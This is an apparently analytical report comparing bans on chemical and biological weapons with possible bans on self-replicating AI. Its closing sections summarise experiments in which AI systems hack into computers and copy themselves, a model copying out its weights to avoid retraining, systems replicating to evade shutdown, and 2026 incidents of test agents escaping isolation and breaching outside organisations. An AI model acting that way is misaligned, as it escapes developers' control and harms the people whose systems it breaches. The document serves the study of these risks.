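Inspectors have verified more destruction under the CWC than under any other ban on a whole class of weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it while OPCW inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. It kept destroying its stock under five presidents, two of them Republicans. Countries also had reasons besides inspections to destroy the weapons, which were old, leaky and of little military use, and people who lived near them wanted them gone.

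The inspectors could confirm that countries had destroyed the weapons they declared, but not that the countries had declared everything. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. An attack like this needs only a few grams, so even a thorough search of a large country could miss the supply.

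Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. By June 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction abroad. An OPCW team then found 26 problems with its declaration, and 19 of them were still unresolved after ten years. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens more people at Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate that November.

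Syria's case supports Iklé, because detection led to very little. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in 2017 and 2018, and CWC members took away Syria's vote in 2021, but Bashar al-Assad kept what he had hidden. Cooperation came from the change of government after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW to Damascus within weeks, and the inspectors arrived with ten years of unanswered questions and a list of more than a hundred suspected sites that Assad had not declared.

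No member has used the CWC's strongest tool, the challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues write that the accused country may get as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. But the accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused may retaliate by demanding an inspection in return.

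An accuser may also have to reveal how it knows where to look. Coe and Vaynman mention research on this disclosure dilemma, in which publishing evidence of one violation makes the next harder to detect. The IAEA's nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection, the special inspection, also has a short record. Romania invited one and North Korea refused one. The possibility of a challenge inspection, which supporters say deters cheating, may have done so in 1997, but governments have less reason to worry after nearly three decades without one.

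### How verification may help a ban survive a change of government

Inspections can help a ban survive a change of government, because the new government can read the reports itself instead of trusting its predecessor's judgement. When Joe Biden extended New START in 2021, he had a decade of data showing that Russia was within the limits. But he had wanted to extend the treaty anyway, so the data may only have made the decision easier to defend. Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal despite favourable inspection reports, since his main objections were to its terms. Inspections seem to matter most to politicians who are undecided, and the measures that persuade them need not be the most useful ones. New START's chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought the treaty did not need its exchange of missile test data, but some senators insisted on it.

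Inspections also build up experienced staff. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 for the INF Treaty. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also trained inspectors and escorts for START I, and that its successor did the same for New START. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. This is good evidence that experience helps governments write the next agreement, but weaker evidence that it keeps the current one working, because Russia and the United States had plenty of experienced inspectors when New START broke down.

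Syria may be the best example of institutional memory outlasting a hostile government. Most OPCW employees can serve for only about seven years, so few of those who questioned Assad's officials in 2014 were still there when he fell. But the OPCW still had their files, and the new inspectors could see from them where to start. With New START gone, American and Russian specialists have no inspections on which to train their replacements. Mayhew and colleagues fear that future negotiators will lack the necessary skills, and they ran a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, officers and officials that included a simulated negotiation. A workshop can teach the principles, but it provides little of the experience gained from hundreds of real inspections.

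Finally, inspections make it hard to leave a ban quietly. North Korea had to break seals and expel inspectors before it could use its stored fuel, so other governments knew within days. They had almost four years before the first test but failed to stop it. Iran's refusals are also on record. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board a February 2026 letter in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable".

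Other governments may have stayed in the NPT because they feared being seen to leave, but this is hard to measure because leaders rarely explain why they did not build a bomb. The IAEA describes the deterrent effect of its safeguards as "essentially non-quantifiable".

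## Bans on living agents: the biological record

Biological weapons are the longest test of a ban on things that can reproduce. Governments have banned them for half a century without an inspectorate to check compliance. In that time the Soviet Union, one of the founding members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), ran a huge secret weapons programme. Even so, biological weapons never spread to dozens of countries, though many people had feared they would.

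### An American president goes first

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the BWC opened for signature. He confined American biological work to defence and asked the defence secretary how to dispose of the existing weapons, in an order reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). He kept chemical weapons for retaliation. Nixon extended the biological ban to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Officials explained that the weapons were unpredictable. The United States also gave up little by renouncing them, because it had nuclear weapons.

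For five years the American ban was only a presidential decision. The Senate did not approve the BWC or the 1925 Geneva Protocol until December 1974, four months after Nixon resigned, and Gerald Ford ratified both in January 1975. By then the United States had no biological weapons left. Cancer researchers had moved into part of the army's main biological laboratory, and a civilian agency had taken over the production plant. Every later president has kept the ban.

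Some officials ignored Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin without anyone outside the agency noticing. Nixon had also allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that defence required, and a later government could use that allowance to justify a great deal of work.

### The Soviet programme

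The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products but also developed weapons for the army. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. It continued under Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Mikhail Gorbachev.

Gorbachev let American inspectors live beside a missile factory, and his foreign minister admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. But Gorbachev did not disclose the Soviet biological weapons programme, even though a senior colleague sent him a written report on it in May 1990. American satellites had already exposed the radar, so he had little to lose by admitting to it, but they could not show what was happening inside a vaccine plant.

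Western intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme from the 1970s but badly underestimated its size. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and complained the next year, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, again without proof that would convince a sceptic.

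The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and described the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Gorbachev privately, partly because they wanted his help on other issues and did not want to weaken him. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything. Wasil and colleagues count the episode as a failure of the BWC to detect a violation, though the convention makes nobody responsible for detecting violations.

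Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, first to George H. W. Bush and then in a newspaper interview, and ordered an end to it. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreigners never entered Russia's main military laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to denying that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia also denies.

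A secret violation can therefore outlast the government that began it, just as a ban can. The Soviet programme had its own budget, factories and career officers, so it could continue without a new decision from each leader. A leader who wanted to end it had to admit that his country had been cheating, and had to rely on the people who ran the programme for the facts. Yeltsin was more willing than Gorbachev to admit the cheating, perhaps because he could blame a state that no longer existed, but his admission did not bind his successor.

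Inspections might also have helped by convincing Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was complying with the ban. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. If he was typical, some of the people who kept the violation going believed they were matching an American program.

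### Why counting does not work

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a plant should have with what it does have. In biology, the accounts would need another term:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts + growth − shipments − losses

The operator controls how much a culture grows, and an inspector cannot check the growth afterwards. If somebody removes a sample, the rest can grow back to match the recorded amount. The IAEA's significant quantity also has no useful equivalent for living agents, because a tiny seed stock is enough to start again.

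The BWC doesn't ban particular quantities either. Its general purpose criterion forbids biological agents and toxins unless their owner holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. An inspector who finds a dangerous organism in a laboratory therefore has to judge why it is there, and a defensive laboratory may have good reasons to keep one.

UN inspectors in Iraq partly avoided this problem by counting supplies instead of organisms. Import records showed that Iraq had bought far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, a month before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. It admitted much more after he defected. So biological inspections can succeed, at least against a country that is careless about its imports. But the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers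 on a defeated country, and no government has offered to accept such powers.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995, after the revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq, BWC members began negotiating an additional agreement, or protocol, that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise text. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported it as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*.

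On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no changes could save it. In his speech (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), he argued that chemical weapons inspections were a poor model. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can list and visit them all. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of biological facilities relevant to the convention, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would have visited only some of those, also chosen at random.

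To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose countries declared half of all relevant laboratories, inspectors visited a tenth of those each year, and they recognised half the violations they saw. The chance of catching a particular violator in a given year would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%, far below the 11% needed to deter even the patient government in the earlier worked example.

Supporters of the protocol wanted declarations, visits and challenge investigations to reinforce each other, so that no government could be sure of hiding a programme. They did not expect routine visits to find weapons. Investigators could, however, have used a defector's tip to choose where to search. Pasechnik's information might have led them straight to the right buildings, although he did not defect until 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the BWC.

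Mahley also worried about commercial secrets and about America's defensive programme, the largest that any participant had described. Both concerns reflect the transparency-security trade-off. He also made a stronger claim, that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide reliable information. If he was right, no level of access would have been enough, and negotiators could not have solved the problem by finding the right balance. Experience in Iraq suggests that he overstated the limits of inspection.

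Some of the protocol's problems did not come from the United States. Mahley quoted another delegation that wanted members to end their export controls once the protocol took effect, which the United States and its allies would not have accepted.

George W. Bush had been president for six months when Mahley spoke, and officials disagreed about whether the change of government explained the US rejection of the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have made the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" the protocol (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Both were defending their own administrations. Mahley said the United States had raised the same concerns since 1995, which suggests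 that Clinton's officials would at least have demanded changes. Even if they had signed, the Senate that rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 might well have rejected this agreement too.

A government that refuses verification may still want the prohibition to last. The United States rejected the protocol but not the ban. Mahley told reporters the same day that the BWC still bound all 143 of its members, according to USINFO (2001).

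### The talks in 2026

Members did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. They had hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, with five working days left, delegates had fully or provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text of its report, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) by CBW Events, an independent service that has reported on BWC meetings since 2006. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists the last session for 7–11 December.

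The high percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because the group works by consensus and delegates who reject the whole text can withdraw their consent to every paragraph. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. In August, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

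Even success in December would leave the BWC without inspectors. The members agree only that their 2027 conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. The proposals that are further along would set up two permanent bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international assistance.

Delegates also disagreed in February about how long the two bodies should last, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some wanted them to expire unless each five-yearly conference renewed them, and others wanted them to continue until a conference decided to end them. Because decisions require consensus, any one government could end the bodies under the first rule by blocking renewal, or keep them running under the second by blocking a decision to end them.

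Members can also send in voluntary reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks them.

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has succeeded despite its weak institutions, since biological weapons did not become widespread. The convention probably deserves some of the credit, because it makes such weapons disreputable and forces any programme to stay secret. But most armed forces had little use for weapons that are hard to control and can infect their own side. The BWC has therefore had few determined opponents, and its record is weak evidence that a similar ban would work on something many governments want.

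### Smallpox and its two repositories

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign shows that people can sometimes eliminate something that copies itself. But the campaign had a good vaccine, the virus had no animal hosts, and patients had an obvious rash. Eradication also took more than a decade of worldwide effort, including by the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

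Laboratories still had the smallpox virus. In 1978 a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in the building where a laboratory was studying it, and died. Over the next few years, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two repositories, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia moved its collection to a Siberian institute called Vector in 1994. Vector had been part of Biopreparat, which according to Alibek had worked on smallpox as a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate it.

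The members of the WHO agreed in 1996 to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus by 30 June 1999. In 1999 they postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they let the United States and Russia keep the virus for research without a firm deadline. They have reviewed the question several times since without setting a new date. Changes of government explain little of this. Bill Clinton supported destruction until he changed his mind in April 1999, and all his successors have kept the American stock. All Russia's leaders have kept the Russian one.

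Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks say that the virus could escape in an accident and that keeping it undermines the norm against the disease. Opponents want to use the stocks to develop better drugs and vaccines in case somebody has a secret supply, which no inspector could rule out. In July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive. The United States had forgotten about the vials for decades rather than hidden them.

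Advances in DNA synthesis then changed what destroying the smallpox stocks would achieve. In 2015, scientists advising the WHO concluded that, because of these advances, nobody could completely rule out the return of smallpox. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. Supporters of destruction argue that the stocks are less necessary for research if laboratories could remake the virus, while opponents argue that destroying them would then provide less safety. Destruction would still remove one source of accidents and make a restart slower, but it could no longer make the end of smallpox permanent, because the information needed to remake the virus would survive.

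### The influenza strain that came back

In 1977 a type of influenza that had vanished from humans twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and soon spread around the world. Older people had been exposed to the virus before and had some immunity, so most of those who fell ill were under about 26 and the pandemic was relatively mild.

Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass from person to person. But the 1977 strain was nearly identical to samples from about 1950, so something had preserved it, most likely a freezer. This is strong evidence that people reintroduced it, but there is much less evidence about who did so or how. Chinese scientists reported in 1978 that the laboratories concerned had not been working with the strain, but one of those scientists, Chu Chi-ming, later told an American colleague that the outbreak was thought to have come from vaccine trials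 on military recruits. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, also thought a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory accident, and saw little sign of a weapon. No government has accepted responsibility.

Nobody could withdraw the 1977 influenza strain once it was spreading. By the time scientists identified it, it had infected people in many countries, most of whom never saw a doctor. Its descendants circulated until 2009, when another influenza virus displaced them, so the effects of the mistake lasted longer than the Soviet Union and most of the governments in power in 1977.

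Some escapes are reversible. In 2004 the SARS virus, which causes severe pneumonia, infected researchers at a Beijing laboratory and spread to several other people. Nine fell ill and one died. The authorities traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended within weeks. SARS patients mostly become infectious after they fall ill, which gives doctors time to isolate them. Influenza is harder to contain because it spreads quickly and often looks like any other fever.

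The 1977 strain is the best evidence of what one mistake with a self-copying agent can do, although no treaty forbade the work that probably released it. The Soviet weapons programme did violate a ban, and it was far larger and more deliberate, but its organisms mostly multiplied only where workers grew them, and the anthrax that leaked in Sverdlovsk rarely passes between people. The effects of violating a ban on self-copying agents multiply only if the agent escapes and can spread without its makers' help.

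### An executive order and a yearly vote

The forgotten smallpox vials were one of several lapses at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. That October, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more dangerous or easier to spread. Supporters of the pause thought such experiments, which were meant to prevent a pandemic, could cause one. Critics said the pause was too broad and that the research helped scientists recognise threats in nature.

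The pause ended in December 2017, under Donald Trump, when officials replaced it with case-by-case reviews. Obama's officials had published guidance for these reviews just before they left office, so the change was only partly a reversal. Joe Biden's administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days. He also stopped federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The rules had changed four times in eleven years. All of them depended on the president and mainly covered government-funded research.

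Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending law to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a clinical trial that would use embryos with heritable genetic changes. No such trial can lawfully begin without the FDA, so this effectively bans clinical germline editing, which alters genes that children would pass on to their own children. Scientists may still study edited embryos in the laboratory with private money.

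This ban is formally weaker than an executive order because it expires every year, but it has been renewed under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, and through changes of control in both houses. Each year's spending bill starts from the previous year's text, so the ban stays unless opponents get it removed. In 2019 a House subcommittee, newly under Democratic control, dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Critics complain that the ban also blocks a treatment that could prevent some inherited diseases, but few politicians want to argue for allowing gene-edited babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created some, and the worldwide outrage made the ban easier to defend.

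The comparison favours the statute, but the two cases differ in more than legal form. The pathogen rules affected research that scientists and government agencies were already doing, whereas nobody in the United States was running trials of germline editing. Nixon's renunciation also began as an executive decision, and it lasted. He had the weapons destroyed and gave the buildings to other users, so a successor who disagreed would have had to rebuild the programme. A president who pauses funding leaves the laboratories and the expertise in place, and the next president can restore the money by signing an order.

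### Banning mirror life before it exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror organism would use the opposite ones. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade. Some of them had been working toward making one and stopped.

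The effort to ban mirror organisms is an attempt to ban a self-replicating thing before the first one exists. It has clear advantages over the other biological bans, because there are no stocks to find or destroy, no army relies on the weapon, and no company would lose a product. The BWC bans agents by purpose, so it would prohibit a government from building a mirror organism as a weapon but would allow a laboratory to build one out of curiosity.

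Scientists and officials discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and much of the argument was about which research to forbid. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese researcher whose laboratory makes them, argued that fear of a distant danger should not stop this work. Others want to halt certain steps well short of a living mirror cell, because it may be too late to negotiate once somebody is close to making one. Halting work at an earlier step protects better, but it forbids more useful research and gives more people a reason to oppose the ban.

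The best-known precedent is the pause that American biologists requested in 1974 on some kinds of genetic engineering. Researchers largely obeyed it, but in less than a year a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules. Governments later relaxed those rules as the dangers proved smaller than feared. If mirror life turns out to be less dangerous than the 38 scientists think, their ban could end the same way without harm. If they are right, the ban would have to hold in every country for as long as the technology exists. So far it depends on current researchers complying voluntarily, and future researchers have made no commitment to do the same.

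## Self-copying software and AI: experiments and incidents

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but programs that copy themselves have been spreading across computer networks since at least the 1980s. People use "self-replication" for three processes that a ban would affect differently. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, people copy the files. A worm copies itself from computer to computer, following only the instructions its author wrote. An AI system might obtain computers, copy its own weights onto them and run the copies, working out the steps as it went.

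A ban can prevent people from copying a model only if it stops the developer from publishing it, because nobody keeps track of who has copies after that. Laws against worms let courts punish the people who write them, but engineers still have to remove the worms. A ban could still control AI systems that copy themselves, because every reported case has been in an experiment and the most capable of these systems run on computers that their developers control.

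### Two worms

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental worm. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The worm spread much faster than Morris expected. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late.

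Students at the University of California, Berkeley, quickly wrote a patch. Livermore disconnected its 825 unclassified computers from the internet after the worm infected six of them, and reconnected them that Friday. Some other institutions wiped their machines or stayed offline for up to a week. Morris later became the first person convicted under a 1986 law against computer fraud. The threat of punishment could have done little to prevent the damage, since Morris caused most of it by mistake.

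The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, lasted far longer. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had just patched, but by January a third of all machines still did not have the patch. Infected computers regularly contacted a set of internet addresses for new instructions, so a group of companies and researchers took over those addresses and cut most of the machines off from the worm's creators. The creators briefly regained control of some machines, used them to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people, and then abandoned the worm.

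*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records from those addresses to study what happened next. The records contain 223 million different internet addresses for 2009 and 120 million for 2013. These figures greatly exaggerate the number of infected machines, because internet providers keep reassigning addresses and one computer can appear under many of them. After correcting for this, the paper found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm's creators abandoned it.

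Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. The comparison may be a little unfair to Germany, where staff said much of the work on Conficker came before the centre opened. But infections seemed to fall even more slowly than people replaced computers running the old Windows XP.

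Monitoring of Conficker recorded most of the infected machines every day, which is better coverage than arms inspectors usually get. But removing the worm required the cooperation of a million owners, most of whom probably didn't know their computers were infected. Some internet providers may also have thought a worm without a controller wasn't worth the trouble. Conficker survived without anyone working on it, unlike the Soviet weapons programme, which outlasted the leaders who began it because thousands of people kept working on it.

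A worm cannot work out new ways to spread, a limitation that an AI system might not share. Conficker's creators had to add new methods in an update, such as spreading through USB drives. An AI system blocked by a patched computer could look for another way in without an update.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, by connecting each to software that let it run commands on a computer and telling it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. In one failed trial,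 the system shut down its own model by mistake.

Critics objected that the test left out the difficult parts. The system started with a working installation of itself and permission to use the computer, so it mainly had to copy files, start programs and fix errors. It did not have to pay for a computer, break into one or avoid detection. The researchers first ran the test between two machines on a local network, but for safety they collected their main results on a single isolated machine. With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

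The 2024 paper also reports that a system copied itself to avoid being shut down, after the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and told the system to copy itself first. The result shows how a person could make a system harder to switch off, but it is not evidence that the system would resist shutdown without such an instruction.

A broader follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves, including one with about 14 billion parameters that could run on a personal computer. Success generally rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But the paper still defined self-replication as a system copying itself to a device "which it has access to". The researchers also reported some cases in which a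 system copied itself without an explicit instruction after finding signs that people meant to shut it down.

### Testing the separate steps

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, introduced a set of tests called RepliBench. It tests separate skills that a system would need outside the laboratory, rather than asking for a whole copy under easy conditions. The 20 groups of tasks cover four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. In one task, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks.

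Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts worked. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing a copy and keeping it running.

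AISI said that models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A system with a 60% chance of success on each of four independent steps would have only a 13% chance of completing all four. The tasks were also simplified versions of the real ones. But a system outside a test might make many attempts, and the report covers only models released up to October 2025.

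Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities that might let an AI system escape human control. Three of the reviewers separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability and applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", lower than the evidence for deception, because the two studies they considered conflict. They read the 2025 Fudan study as evidence that models can replicate and the original RepliBench study as evidence that they cannot.

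The two studies' results could both be right, because the Fudan systems completed an easy version of the whole task, while the models in RepliBench completed parts of a harder one. Uuk and colleagues note that neither study showed a system copying itself repeatedly against realistic obstacles. They rated the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and considered only models available by mid-2025.

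### Results from 2026

A later experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, removed one of the main objections to the Fudan work. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the AI system had to break into a second computer before it could copy anything there. A run succeeded if a working copy of the model answered questions on the second computer.

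| Model | Availability | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Open weights | 33% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore show skill at the task more than self-replication. The percentages leave out runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Such refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can easily remove the refusal behavior.

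The researchers then tested whether the copies could make further copies. They gave the smaller Qwen model one instruction on a computer in Canada, and it copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy started the next without human help, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This demonstration was not typical. In the laboratory version, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third.

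The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had one deliberate weakness and no software to detect an intruder, and the system did not have to work out which computer to attack. Every target also had the expensive chips the model needed. Air and colleagues think the hardest part for a system outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, insecure computers with such chips. Their experiment therefore answers the objection about access, but does not show whether a system could support itself or avoid detection for long.

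These tests measured what systems could do when told to. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. In another experiment, which Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%, so the behaviour depended heavily on a situation the researchers had created. A person could still instruct a system to spread, which limits how much this matters for a ban.

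### The incidents of 2026

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI systems acted well outside the limits their developers had set, though no one has reported self-replication in either. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, a research group that investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

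There were many agents, but nobody has reported that any of them copied its model to an outside computer and ran there. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. A developer can contain agents that run on a closed model because it controls access to the model. If the same agents had been running from copied weights on other people's computers, OpenAI could not have switched them off.

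The second case looks more like a worm. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems, though the model itself did not reach them.

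Both incidents are evidence more about control than about copying, because two leading AI companies failed to contain systems they were testing for dangerous abilities. A ban on self-replicating AI would have the same weakness if it relied on developers to test safely for self-replication.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them a working copy. Even if it later deletes the files, by choice or under a court order, the earlier downloads still work. The World Health Organization could gather the declared smallpox stocks into two repositories because a limited number of laboratories had them. Nobody knows how many people hold copies of a popular open-weight model, and each of them can make more.

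Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a user with the weights can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any separate monitoring. If researchers find a new weakness in a closed model, its developer can fix it for every user at once. With a published model, the developer can only release a better version and hope that people adopt it, and anyone who wants to exploit the weakness will keep using the old one.

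In the Palisade experiment, some systems downloaded the same model from Hugging Face instead of copying the weights from the first computer. A ban would still have some effect after a dangerous model was published, because a large public library could remove the model and make such downloads harder. Removing it would not affect copies that people had already saved.

Open models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. AISI put the gap at four to eight months, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in 2026 that it was about four months. On the Palisade test, a small open model matched GPT-5.4 within two months of its release, although Claude Opus 4.6 remained well ahead.

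If closed models reach a dangerous capability first, governments may therefore have only months to stop somebody from publishing a model that has it. The Fudan researchers tested models from American, Chinese, French and Emirati developers, so one country's ban would not be enough. A ban that fails after two years can still be valuable. AISI describes such a delay as a buffer in which defenders can prepare, for instance by repairing the weaknesses that a new model can find.

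### A violation that nobody can undo

In the repeated game, a country could end a cheater's advantage by arming too. Suppose instead that a completed violation gives a permanent advantage. Each government still gets 3 a year if all show restraint and 1 a year if all arm. A government that completes a violation gets 5 a year forever. If the others catch it before then, everyone arms and it gets 1 a year forever.

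Let p be the chance of being caught in time, and let δ again be the weight a government gives to next year. Compliance pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ p × 1/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × 5/(1 − δ)

The factor 1/(1 − δ) appears in every term and cancels, leaving

3 ≥ 5 − 4p, and therefore p ≥ 50%

A government's patience no longer affects how easily it is deterred. In the repeated game, an 11% chance of detection was enough to deter a patient government (δ = 0.9), because it feared losing many years of restraint. Here it also expects many years of advantage from cheating, and the two effects cancel out. Very impatient governments are easier to deter than in the repeated game, because one that is caught in time no longer gains even one year from cheating.

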